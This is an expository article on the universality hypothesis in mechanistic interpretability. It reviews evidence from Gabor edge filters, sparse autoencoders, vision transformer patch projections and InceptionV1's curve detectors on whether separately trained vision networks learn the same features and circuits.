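# The universality hypothesis in vision circuits research, tested on convolutional networks and vision transformers

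## What the universality hypothesis claims and how it can be tested

The universality hypothesis is the claim that separately trained neural networks end up with the same internal parts, connected in the same ways. Its best-known statement is in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the opening essay of the Circuits thread. In this series of short articles in the online journal Distill, researchers at OpenAI and their collaborators tried to explain InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, neuron by neuron. Distill put the network's size at around 10,000 neurons, many but few enough for a group to study, and described the articles as early-stage exploratory research.

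Olah and colleagues had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, and they drew most of their examples from one model. If the universality hypothesis holds and other networks contain the same parts, that work also provides some understanding of those networks.

### From an image to activations

A convolutional network (CNN) such as InceptionV1 receives an image as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. Its first layer consists of filters, which are blocks of numbers a few pixels wide. The network slides each filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative (a step called ReLU). Each filter produces one map, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. The second layer runs its own filters over the first layer's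 maps, and later layers repeat the process until the last one gives a score for each class.

The values at any layer are called its activations. Researchers count each filter's output as one neuron, or unit, even though the network computes it at every position in the image. The activations of a layer's neurons at a single position form a vector, so the layer's full response is a grid of vectors.

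A vision transformer (ViT) takes a different route. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into square patches of side $P$, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16. The model flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and multiplies it by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, 768 in the "Base" size. It adds a second learned vector for the patch's position, and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The sequence $z_0$ then passes through a stack of blocks, twelve of them in the Base model:

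$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

LN rescales each vector. MSA is self-attention, in which every patch receives a weighted mixture of information from all the patches, with weights that the model computes from the vectors themselves. The MLP is a small two-layer network that processes each patch separately. MSA and the MLP each add their output to the existing vectors, and this running sum is the residual stream. The classifier then makes its prediction from the class token.

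Comparing the two designs is useful because certain facts about images are built into a CNN. Its filters each cover only a small neighbourhood, and shifting the image shifts the response. In a ViT, only the MLP layers have these properties. Attention can connect patches anywhere in the image from the first block, and at the start of training the position vectors contain no information about which patches are neighbours. So if a ViT and a CNN contain the same feature, shared architecture is a much weaker explanation than it would be for two CNNs.

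What should count as a neuron is less obvious in a ViT. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Inside the MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the individual coordinates meaningful. Nothing singles out the coordinates of the residual stream like this, so one could rotate the whole space without changing the computation. Searching for matching single units therefore makes sense for the 3,072 hidden units in each MLP of the Base model, but much less for the 768 coordinates of the residual stream.

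### The three claims of "Zoom In"

Olah and colleagues put forward three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and may be a single neuron. A feature is meaningful if it responds to a property of the input that a person can put into words. The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, and that people can study both rigorously. The third claim, in full, is "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

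Their leading example was curve detectors, neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 (mixed3b) that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each prefers one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. The circuit that produces them can also be interpreted. A 5-by-5 grid of weights links each simpler curve detector in an earlier layer to each of the later ones. The positive weights lie along the shape of the curve when the two detectors prefer similar orientations, and the weights are inhibitory when they prefer opposite ones. The pattern of weights rotates with the preferred curve from one member of the family to the next. This is an example of equivariance, in which transforming the input produces a matching transformation in the response and, in this case, in the wiring.

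High-low frequency detectors were the less intuitive example. They respond where fine texture on one side meets a coarse or smooth pattern on the other, which often happens at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. They too come in families that differ by orientation. They are an interesting case for universality because Olah and colleagues found them unexpectedly, rather than by looking for something theory had predicted.

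The essay modelled its three claims on those Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong. The essay treats a strong version of a belief as worth stating even at the risk of such an error.

### The evidence, and the evidence they wanted

Their evidence for the third claim came from a couple of low-level features. They showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four CNN classifiers with different layouts: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also reported low-level features of this kind in InceptionV3 and in residual networks (CNNs whose layers add to a running sum). They found such features in models trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet, the usual collection of labelled object images. The features also formed repeatedly in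 plain CNNs that they trained from scratch on ImageNet.

They called this evidence anecdotal, which seems right. Both families sit in early layers, where almost everyone already expected some agreement because the first layer of a vision model was known to learn Gabor filters, striped patterns under a bell-shaped envelope that respond to edges. The essay has no rule for deciding when a neuron in one model matches a neuron in another, and all the models are convolutional. The observations concern only features, so the words "and circuits" in the claim had no comparative evidence behind them yet.

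The 2020 essay does not report a demonstration of the universality hypothesis in image models, or evidence that the circuits are analogous as well. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) credits it with both. Later articles in the thread compared wiring.

Earlier work on "convergent learning" had already found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but Olah and colleagues did not think correlation settled the matter. A neuron that detects fur and a neuron that detects the bodies of dogs will fire on many of the same photographs, so a sceptic could accept every such correlation and still deny that the two networks share a feature. Olah and colleagues therefore asked for evidence of another kind. Researchers would first characterise several features properly, then show that those features, and not merely ones that correlate with them, form in many models. To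 establish the claim about circuits, they would also have to find analogous features over several layers of multiple models and show that the same structure of weights forms between them in each model.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" gives seven lines of argument for characterising a feature. Four concern responses: to images optimised to excite the neuron, to photographs that excite it, to synthetic stimuli, and to rotated photographs. The other three concern weights: how earlier features produce the neuron's response, how later features use it, and whether a circuit written by hand behaves like the original. The response tests are fairly easy to repeat on a new model. The weight tests require understanding the neighbouring features first, which partly explains why recurring features have been easier to report than recurring circuits.

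### What hung on the answer

Olah and colleagues thought their programme could continue if universality failed, but its purpose would change. They compared this to a world in which every species had cells with entirely different organelles. Biologists there would focus on the cells of a few important species and hardly study cells in general.

If universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to pick a handful of models that matter to society, study each one separately, and hope that these models did not change every year. The essay also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer between models and others have to be learned from scratch. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) argue in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that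 if every model has different circuits, detailed manual work on them makes little sense and automated methods are a better use of effort.

If universality extended to brains, an artificial network might also reveal a feature that biologists had not yet seen but could then find. Olah and colleagues thought finding one would be extremely strong evidence for the hypothesis, and some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors to them as a candidate.

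### Strong and weak universality

Chughtai and colleagues later distinguished strong universality from weak universality. Strong universality means that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, an intermediate possibility, models follow common principles but each implements them with a somewhat arbitrary selection of features and circuits.

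Chughtai and colleagues drew the distinction between weak and strong universality from a case where they could work out everything a network did. They trained small networks to compose the elements of finite groups. In one task, the network is given two ways of shuffling five objects and must find the single shuffle equivalent to doing both. Each finite group has a finite list of basic ways to write its elements as matrices (its irreducible representations), and any sufficiently rich representation on the list will work for the calculation. The networks consistently used the same method, which was to turn both inputs into matrices, multiply them, and read off the answer, but they differed in which representations they used. The main network for the shuffling task relied on two of the six non-trivial representations. Networks trained from other random starting points varied in which representations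 they learned, how many, and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues took this as compelling evidence for the weak form of universality and against the strong one.

The case is unusually clean because the full set of options was known beforehand. Nobody has such a set for vision, so weak universality may become unfalsifiable there, since one can describe any difference between two vision models as a different selection from a shared set that no one has written down. To be testable, the claim needs an independent account of what is in the set, or at least a limit on its size.

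Definitions of weak and strong universality also vary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) stays close to the definitions of Chughtai and colleagues. Barez and colleagues call universality weak when models converge on the same algorithms through different internal representations, and strong when the representations themselves converge. Similar representations in two networks with unrelated circuits would therefore count towards strong universality under Barez and colleagues' definition, but not under the older one. Barez and colleagues consider their strong form less well supported than their weak form because its evidence comes mostly from similarity scores that recent studies have found fragile.

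A test of universality also depends on how different the compared models are. Gurnee and colleagues point out that every test varies something, such as the random seed, the data, the training method or the architecture, and they assume that a new seed is the smallest change. A feature that does not recur across seeds is unlikely to recur across architectures, but recurrence across seeds does not show that a ViT will have the feature.

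### Five things "the same" can mean

The word "analogous" in the third claim is still imprecise. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that analogous features have no standard definition. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four levels at which networks can be similar: input-output behaviour, algorithm, information in the representation, and the specialised role of an individual component. A slightly different division fits the existing experiments on vision models.

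| Kind of sameness | What two networks share | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | The weights on the pixels themselves | Lay first-layer weights side by side |
| Tuning | The way a feature's response changes as one property of the stimulus changes | Show both networks the same controlled stimuli |
| Wiring | The pattern of weights between corresponding features | Match the features at both ends, then compare the weights |
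| Layer geometry | Which images a whole layer treats as similar | Compare all pairs of images in each network, for example with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 |
| Concept | The nameable thing that excites a feature, such as a dog | Compare labels, or the images that excite each feature most |

Two networks can have the same layer geometry even if their individual neurons don't match. Suppose network A has a layer of two neurons, whose activations $a$ and $b$ measure vertical and horizontal edges. Network B has two neurons with activations $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. An image with only a vertical edge gives $(1, 0)$ in A and about $(0.71, 0.71)$ in B; one with only a horizontal edge gives $(0, 1)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$. The distance between the two images is $\sqrt{2}$ in both networks. Every other pair of images is also equally far apart in both, because B's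 layer is a rotated and mirrored copy of A's. Yet neither neuron in B has the tuning of either neuron in A. Comparing neurons one by one would therefore suggest that universality fails, while comparing whole layers would show a perfect match. If features are directions, both networks in a sense have the same features, since adding B's two activations and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives back $a$.

The other kinds of similarity can also occur without one another. Shifting a Gabor filter's stripes by half a cycle reverses the sign of every weight, but both versions prefer edges of the same orientation. Neurons can also have similar tuning but different wiring. A network could build a curve detector from short straight lines along an arc or from smaller curve detectors, and the resulting neurons might respond almost identically. InceptionV1 does some of both. Neurons can even represent the same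 concept but differ in tuning. InceptionV1 has some neurons for dog heads that face left and others for dog heads at any angle. Both are "dog" features, but flipping a photograph left to right would distinguish them.

The standard in *Zoom In* requires features in different networks to have the same tuning and then the same wiring. Neither a high CKA score nor a list of shared concepts meets this standard, though either may be worth knowing.

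### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Real networks have a worse version of the problem in the two-neuron example. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues described one in InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. The optimised images for this neuron contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle property in common. Such neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight represents 25 possible connections.

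Their explanation was superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has neurons. In one layer of InceptionV1 they found a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Little information is lost as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, because later layers can still recover which was present. Geometry also helps, because a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular.

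Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the effect in very small networks. The model, as Bereska and Gavves set it out, squeezes a list of features $x$ into a shorter vector and then tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

With five features and two dimensions, the network stores more features as they become rarer in the data, with some interference between them. That large networks do the same is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues stress that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since such neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

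Superposition makes universality harder to test. Two networks might contain exactly the same features but pack them into neurons differently, so that hardly any neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. Superposition also affects the weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats this as a central obstacle to reading circuits across a whole model, and comparing the wiring of two models means dealing with it in both.

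Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual attempt to undo the packing. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i), \qquad x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is, and $w_i$, $c_i$ and $b$ are further numbers that the SAE learns. The dictionary has several times more entries than the layer has neurons. Training minimises

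$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity and so pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero on any given input, with $\lambda$ setting how hard. Designers usually hold the directions $d_i$ at unit length, or weight the penalty by their length, because otherwise the SAE could shrink every $f_i$ and lengthen every $d_i$ to escape it. If each real feature is present only occasionally, the cheapest faithful description should be one that gives each feature its own entry.

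*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model. Anthropic, the company behind the work, reports that a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied the method to InceptionV1, the network where the Circuits thread began. One neuron in that network responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into two ordinary curve detectors, plus a leftover feature that still responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected that the leftover feature was a fault of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with larger $\lambda$. The leftover feature shrank and the two single-curve features grew, as expected if the neuron's response to both orientations came from two features sharing it. Gorton presents this as an early report based on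 examples, without a systematic survey of the layer.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also work on transformers. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes an SAE for the patch vectors of a ViT and warns that the common practice of naming a feature from the images that activate it most strongly can fail when the feature is not confined to one part of the image. *SALVE* (2025) trained SAEs on a CNN, ResNet-18, and on a ViT, and found features in each that line up with particular classes, such as churches or springer spaniels. The two networks therefore share concepts at the level of class labels, but their features may still differ in tuning and wiring.

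Barez and colleagues report that retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the same activations with a different random seed often reproduces fewer than half of its features, and that frequent, clear features are the most likely to recur. SAEs trained on two networks would therefore find somewhat different features even if the networks were identical inside. A low match between a convolutional network and a vision transformer means little until someone has measured how closely the features match between two SAEs trained on the convolutional network alone.

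## Edge filters in the first layer

Olah and colleagues began their argument for universality with the first layer. They took it as widely accepted that vision models trained on natural images learn Gabor filters there. They then asked whether, if later layers also contain meaningful features, it would be surprising for the same features to form in those layers of other models and to connect in the same ways. The strength of this argument depends on why Gabor filters appear in first layers and whether every kind of vision model has them.

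### What a Gabor filter is

A Gabor filter is a wave multiplied by a bell curve. Its weight at the pixel $(x, y)$, measured from the filter's centre, is

$$g(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{u^2 + \gamma^2 v^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos(2\pi k u + \psi)$$

$$u = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta, \qquad v = -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta$$

Here $u$ is the distance across the stripes and $v$ the distance along them. The angle $\theta$ rotates the pattern, which determines the edge orientation the filter responds to most strongly. The frequency $k$ is the number of cycles per pixel, so at $k = 1/8$ one light stripe and one dark stripe together span eight pixels. The phase $\psi$ shifts the stripes relative to the bell curve. At $\psi = 0$ a light stripe sits in the middle with dark ones on both sides, so the filter matches a thin line. When $\psi$ is a quarter of a cycle, the centre falls between a light stripe and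 a dark one, so the filter matches the boundary between a bright region and a dark region. The width of the bell curve is $\sigma$, and a $\gamma$ below 1 stretches the curve along the stripes.

Neuroscientists use the same formula for simple cells, which are neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), describe the receptive fields of these cells (the patterns of light and dark that excite them) as localised, oriented and bandpass, properties that correspond to $\sigma$, $\theta$ and $k$ in the formula. "Bandpass" means that a cell responds to stripes of a certain fineness and ignores much finer or coarser ones. The range is usually one to two octaves, where an octave is a doubling of $k$. A Gabor filter has this range, measured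 at half its peak response, when $\sigma k$ is between about 0.56 (one octave) and 0.31 (two octaves), so only one or two full cycles fit under the bell curve.

The edge filters match real neurons less closely than clean pictures of receptive fields suggest. Pandey, Pachitariu and colleagues (2022), in *Structured random receptive fields enable informative sensory encodings*, point out that researchers commonly get those pictures by smoothing the recordings or fitting Gabor functions to them. The raw receptive fields are noisy, and a model that treats them as random draws from a distribution with the right overall structure fit V1 data from mice and monkeys well.

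### Edge filters without a task

An algorithm can find these filters without ever classifying anything. Olshausen and Field's method, sparse coding, takes small patches of natural images and describes each patch $I$ as a weighted sum of basis functions $\phi_i$, which it learns by minimising

$$\sum_{x,y}\Big(I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i)$$

The penalty $S$, which can be the absolute value, grows with the size of the coefficient $a_i$. A sparse autoencoder makes the same trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, but on a network's activations instead of pixels. The algorithm alternates between finding the best coefficients for some patches with the basis functions fixed and adjusting the basis functions to reduce the remaining error. It uses no labels or layers. The longer account in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) proposes that a strategy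 of keeping activity sparse in response to natural images may explain the receptive fields of simple cells.

A comparison with principal component analysis (PCA) shows that the sparsity penalty is essential. PCA finds the directions along which patches vary most, using only correlations between pairs of pixels. In natural images, these correlations depend mainly on the distance and direction between the two pixels, and hardly at all on the pair's position. When this holds, the principal components are sine and cosine waves that fill the whole patch; Pandey and colleagues work through the calculation for one-dimensional signals. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, stress that much of the important structure in images goes beyond pairwise statistics. When they computed the principal components of 8-by-8 patches from natural scenes, they did not get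 a full set of receptive fields resembling those of simple cells.

An edge is a place where waves of many frequencies line up, and pairwise correlations do not capture that alignment. An algorithm needs many non-zero coefficients to describe one edge with waves that fill the patch, but only a few if it uses short, local stripes, so a penalty on activity favours the stripes.

In 1997, Bell and Sejnowski found similar edge filters using independent component analysis, which looks for filters whose outputs on natural images are as statistically independent of one another as possible. This method also needs no labels.

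### A fact about images or about networks

Finding Gabor-like filters in both AlexNet and ResNet may be only weak support for the universality hypothesis. If a short algorithm with no layers also finds them in photographs, the networks may share these filters because of the structure of photographs rather than anything about neural networks.

A small experiment provides similar evidence. *Are Gabor Kernels Optimal for Iris Recognition?* (2020) compares filters trained on pictures of the human iris from two starting points, random weights and Gabor filters, and reports that both led to similar filters. Of the three filter sizes tested, the smallest became plain edge detectors and the middle size became blob detectors, neither with the properties of a Gabor filter. Only the largest kept some of those properties. Training therefore moved the smaller filters away from the Gabor form even when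 they began with it. Iris pictures and the task of recognising people are both unusual, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

A reasonable reply to the objection is that the hypothesis claims only that analogous features form, not why they form. Someone who wants to reuse an explanation of InceptionV1 on a new model only needs the new model to contain the same features. A cause that lies in the images would help, since every model trained on photographs is exposed to it. But the claim would then depend on the kind of image, and each later feature would need its own explanation, because the statistics of small patches explain edge filters but not dog-head detectors.

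The filters learned from natural images depend on the training objective as well as the images. PCA and sparse coding learn different filters from natural scenes because they optimise different things. The success of sparse coding shows that Gabor filters are a good code for photographs, but ordinary image classifiers aren't trained with the sparse coding objective, so it doesn't show that they learn Gabor filters for that reason.

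### What surveys of trained CNNs found

A CNN's first layer contains colour filters as well as Gabor filters. Yosinski and colleagues argued in 2014 that different CNNs form similar early filters, which mostly resemble Gabor filters and colour blobs. A colour-opponent filter has positive weights on one colour and negative weights on another, such as orange and blue. It responds to the difference between the two colours and responds little to overall brightness.

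Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, who summarise that earlier work, carried out a much larger comparison. They collected 647 public CNNs, trained on 71 datasets for 11 kinds of task, and extracted more than 1.4 billion filters of 3 by 3 weights. They scaled each filter by its largest weight and used PCA to express it as a combination of nine basic patterns. For any two groups of filters they then compared how the coefficients of each pattern were distributed:

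$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i \hat{a}_i \, \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{sym}}(P_i \,\|\, Q_i)$$

$P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the two distributions for pattern $i$, $\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{sym}}$ is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and $\hat{a}_i$ is the share of the variation that the pattern accounts for. A value of zero means the distributions agree.

By this measure, the filters were similar across most tasks and most kinds of image. Retraining small networks from new random seeds usually changed them very little. $D$ stayed below 0.00053 for one ResNet, though it reached 0.026 for MobileNetv2. Many of the larger differences came from layers full of near-zero or near-duplicate filters. Networks trained on synthetic pictures of fractals stood out somewhat, even though their filters were of better quality than average. Their variation was spread differently over the nine patterns, which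 fits the idea that image statistics matter.

Gavrikov and Keuper's most interesting result for universality is that, among classifiers, the largest differences between models were in the last layers and also in the early ones. They note that this goes against the prevailing view that early layers are generic and the common advice to freeze them when adapting a model to new data.

This result does not refute the claim that first layers learn Gabor filters. The database contains only 3-by-3 filters, which excludes the standard first layers of AlexNet (11 by 11) and of InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 (7 by 7). Nine weights are also too few to tell a Gabor filter from a simpler light-dark contrast. Finally, $D$ compares whole populations of filters, so two networks could have the same mix and use it quite differently.

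Spatial patterns in deeper layers are easier to see in depthwise-separable CNNs. An ordinary filter combines all the maps of the previous layer, which obscures its spatial pattern. A depthwise filter covers only one map, and a separate step mixes the maps afterwards. Babaiee and colleagues clustered millions of depthwise filters from all the layers of trained networks. According to *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025), they found a few distinct classes that resemble Gaussian functions (bell curves) and their derivatives. The first derivative of a bell curve has a light lobe next to a dark one, much like a Gabor filter with a quarter-cycle phase. The 2025 paper also reports that networks built on the ConvNeXt architecture performed almost as well with idealised filters from this family in place of their learned ones.

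This regularity may have a third source besides images and networks. Decades earlier, mathematicians working on computer vision had shown that a few axioms for the first stage of image processing are satisfied only by Gaussian functions and their derivatives. A filter can therefore recur because it is a sensible way to process anything laid out on a grid. That would explain why the same few shapes appear at every depth, including in layers whose input is a feature map rather than an image.

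### The first layer of a vision transformer

Each output of a ViT's patch projection $E$ is a weighted sum of the patch's pixels, like the output of a filter in a CNN. But the ViT's filter moves a whole patch at a time, so it is applied to each edge at only one position, and no ReLU follows. The outputs go straight into the residual stream, whose individual coordinates have no special status, so searching $E$ for individual Gabor filters is a weaker test than it is in a CNN.

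Dosovitskiy and colleagues instead displayed the leading principal components of the filters in ViT-L/32, a model with 32-pixel patches. They wrote that these "resemble plausible basis functions for a low-dimensional representation" of the fine structure in each patch. This is a weaker claim than that the model learned Gabor filters, which their method could not have shown. If the filters were small Gabors scattered evenly over the patch, the correlation between two weights would depend only on their offset, and the principal components would still be waves that fill the patch. Filters that were not local could produce the same components.

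More recent evidence suggests that the projection depends on how the model is trained. In *Quick ViTs*, Nordström and colleagues (2025) compared DeiT III, a training method that uses class labels, with DINOv2, which doesn't. They report more high-frequency patterns in the learned projection filters under DINOv2 and clearer patterns under DeiT III. They saw this both in ordinary ViTs and in their own variant, which they trained on ImageNet with each method. This observation is a remark in an appendix, based on looking at the first 16 principal components, without any measurement. If it holds, the training images alone do not determine the first layer of a ViT.

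*An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Chen, Xie and He, 2021) introduces MoCo v3, which trains a ViT without labels by making its outputs agree for two crops of the same photograph and differ for crops of different photographs. Training was unstable, with sudden jumps in the gradients that appeared first in the patch projection and reached the last layers tens of steps later. Chen, Xie and He therefore froze the projection at its random starting values and trained only the rest of the network.

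Freezing the random projection raised accuracy by 0.4, 0.6 and 1.7 percentage points at three increasing learning rates, to 73.4% at the highest. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy by training a linear classifier on the outputs of the finished network. Freezing also helped with three other methods of training without labels, by 0.8 points for SimCLR, 1.3 for BYOL and 0.6 for SwAV. In a longer run, a ViT-Base with a frozen random projection reached 76.5%.

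A random projection can work because it loses nothing. A 16-by-16 patch with three colours has 768 values, and ViT-Base maps them to 768 outputs. A random square matrix is almost certain to be invertible. If $g$ is any Gabor filter, $x$ the patch and $z = Ex$ the output, then

$$g \cdot x = \big((E^{-1})^{\top} g\big) \cdot z$$

so a later layer can recover the Gabor filter's exact response with a suitable set of weights. Chen and colleagues make the same point in words, that a random projection should be enough to preserve the information in the patch.

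They argue that freezing the layer only narrows the range of solutions, so a learned projection could in principle do at least as well, and the improvement must come from easier training. The models still became unstable when the learning rate was too high. *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that a learned projection gave better results than a frozen one in the much smaller ViT-Tiny. This is likely because ViT-Tiny has only 192 outputs per patch, so its projection has to discard three quarters of the dimensions, and the choice of which to discard matters. That choice also matters in the ViT-L/32 that Dosovitskiy and colleagues plotted, which reduces 3,072 values to 1,024.

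The importance of the first layer's filters also depends on how freely the later layers can adapt. Pandey and colleagues studied networks with a fixed random first layer followed by a ReLU, in which only the final readout learns. In these networks, random filters structured like real receptive fields needed fewer training examples and fewer neurons than filters of pure noise. A readout alone cannot undo a poor first layer, but twelve trainable transformer blocks can undo an invertible one. Nordström and colleagues tested an intermediate case, a model variant whose early blocks handle features in fixed sets of rotated and mirrored versions. It reached 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet with a projection built to supply such sets and 82.4% with an unrestricted learned projection.

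A standard ViT with 16-pixel patches therefore doesn't need to learn Gabor filters in its first layer, because they are available there either way. It may detect edges slightly later. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads in the lowest blocks attend only to nearby patches. These heads were less pronounced in hybrid models, where a CNN processes the image first, so they suggested that the heads do a job similar to that of early convolutional layers. The hybrids were slightly more accurate than plain ViTs at small computing budgets, but the advantage disappeared in larger models. A better place to look for Gabor filters in a ViT would be the product of $E$ and the input weights of the first MLP, whose individual units do have a special status. Even that would be approximate, because attention mixes the patches before the MLP receives them.

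### From the first layer to the later ones

The first layer is unrepresentative of the rest of a network. Every model's first layer takes pixels as input, so the problem is nearly the same for all of them. Later layers take the features their own network has already formed, so when two networks differ slightly at one layer, their next layers receive different inputs.

The same spatial patterns of weights recur in depthwise filters at all depths. This does not show that the features in later layers are universal, because what a filter detects depends on its input. A light-dark contrast filter detects an edge when applied to pixels, and the place where the fur stops when applied to a map of fur texture. Another network could have a filter of the same shape without having a map of fur texture.

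The frozen ViT's first layer contains random numbers and shares no filters with any CNN, yet the layers above it learn to represent photographs well. Those layers may or may not contain the features found in InceptionV1, and we can't tell which from the first layer. Whether first layers agree is therefore weak evidence of whether later layers do. Olah and colleagues present the step from first layers to later ones as a pair of questions, and it is a good reason to investigate. Answering them requires examining the later layers themselves, and curve detectors, one step up from edges, are the best-studied place to start.

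## Curve detectors in convolutional networks and vision transformers

The Circuits researchers chose curve detectors as a test case in a dispute over whether neurons detect meaningful features. Some papers had reported neurons that detect eyes, heads or cars. Others argued that networks rely mainly on texture, or on patterns too subtle for people to see. Curve detectors were a good test case because artificial curves are easy to draw and the neurons are only a few layers deep, so researchers can trace every connection back to the pixels. Sceptics who accepted that these neurons detect curves would have to accept that networks learn at least one meaningful feature beyond the first layer.

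It is a little surprising that InceptionV1 has curve-detecting neurons, because it was trained only to classify photographs, not to detect curves. The researchers also regard curve detection across natural images as arguably unsolved in classical computer vision.

### Four claims about ten neurons

Layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors. The Circuits researchers suspected that people who disagreed about whether such neurons "detect curves" often meant different things by the phrase, so they distinguished four meanings.

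- Causality: the neurons respond to curves themselves, and not to something that tends to appear alongside curves.
- Generality: they respond to many sorts of curve, over a wide range of radii and largely regardless of colour, brightness and texture.
- Purity: they have no meaningful second function.
- Family: between them, they cover every orientation.

A neuron can pass some of these tests and fail others. A clock detector would fire on many curves but still fail on causality. A neuron that responded equally to curves and cat faces could pass on causality and generality but would fail on purity.

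Some of the experiments took a lot of manual work, so the researchers ran them on only one neuron, 3b:379. They expected the main ideas to apply to the other nine.

### Tests on photographs

The first test was feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an image to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible. For the curve neurons it produced curves every time, even when the researchers added a term that rewarded differences between the images. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the neuron's response, so the images are good evidence that curves cause the neurons to fire. But the method only shows what excites a neuron most, and could miss a second kind of stimulus that excites it more weakly.

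The researchers therefore measured 3b:379 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where its average value before the ReLU is about −200 and it fires in only 11% of cases. When it fires, its activations follow an exponential distribution, so strong responses are far rarer than weak ones.

The image crops that activate the neuron most strongly contain curves like the one in its feature visualisation. Weak positive activations come from curves that are too flat or slightly turned. Activations near zero come mostly from straight lines and crops without arcs, along with some curves about 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. The most negative activations come from curves more than 45 degrees from that orientation.

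Many of the most exciting photographs show clocks, which is exactly the sort of correlation that could fool a researcher. To rule it out, the Circuits researchers calculated where each response came from. Before the ReLU, the neuron's value is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer:

$$z = b + \sum_{c,p} w_{c,p}\, a_{c,p}$$

Here $a_{c,p}$ is the activation of neuron $c$ at position $p$ in the window that 3b:379 receives, $w_{c,p}$ is the weight on it, and $b$ is a constant. Each product $w_{c,p}\,a_{c,p}$ is one neuron's contribution. As Olah and colleagues point out, the formula is slightly simplified because it ignores a ReLU in a narrow intermediate step. The researchers then generated images from these contributions, and the images showed the curves in the photographs.

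Next, one of the researchers labelled over 800 crops by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. He drew a fixed number from each activation range so that the rare strong responses were well represented, and sorted the crops into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. His labels matched the activations well. The neuron also responded to a fair number of crops he had not labelled as curves, and the contribution images showed that many of these contained faint curves. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell subtle curves from illusions. The researchers suggest that the neuron was better than he was at recognising curves.

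That may be true, but the argument is a little circular. The contribution images show which earlier features excited the neuron, and an earlier feature can also respond to a curve that isn't there. Having a second person look for curves in the disputed crops, without knowing the neuron's response, would have been a more independent check.

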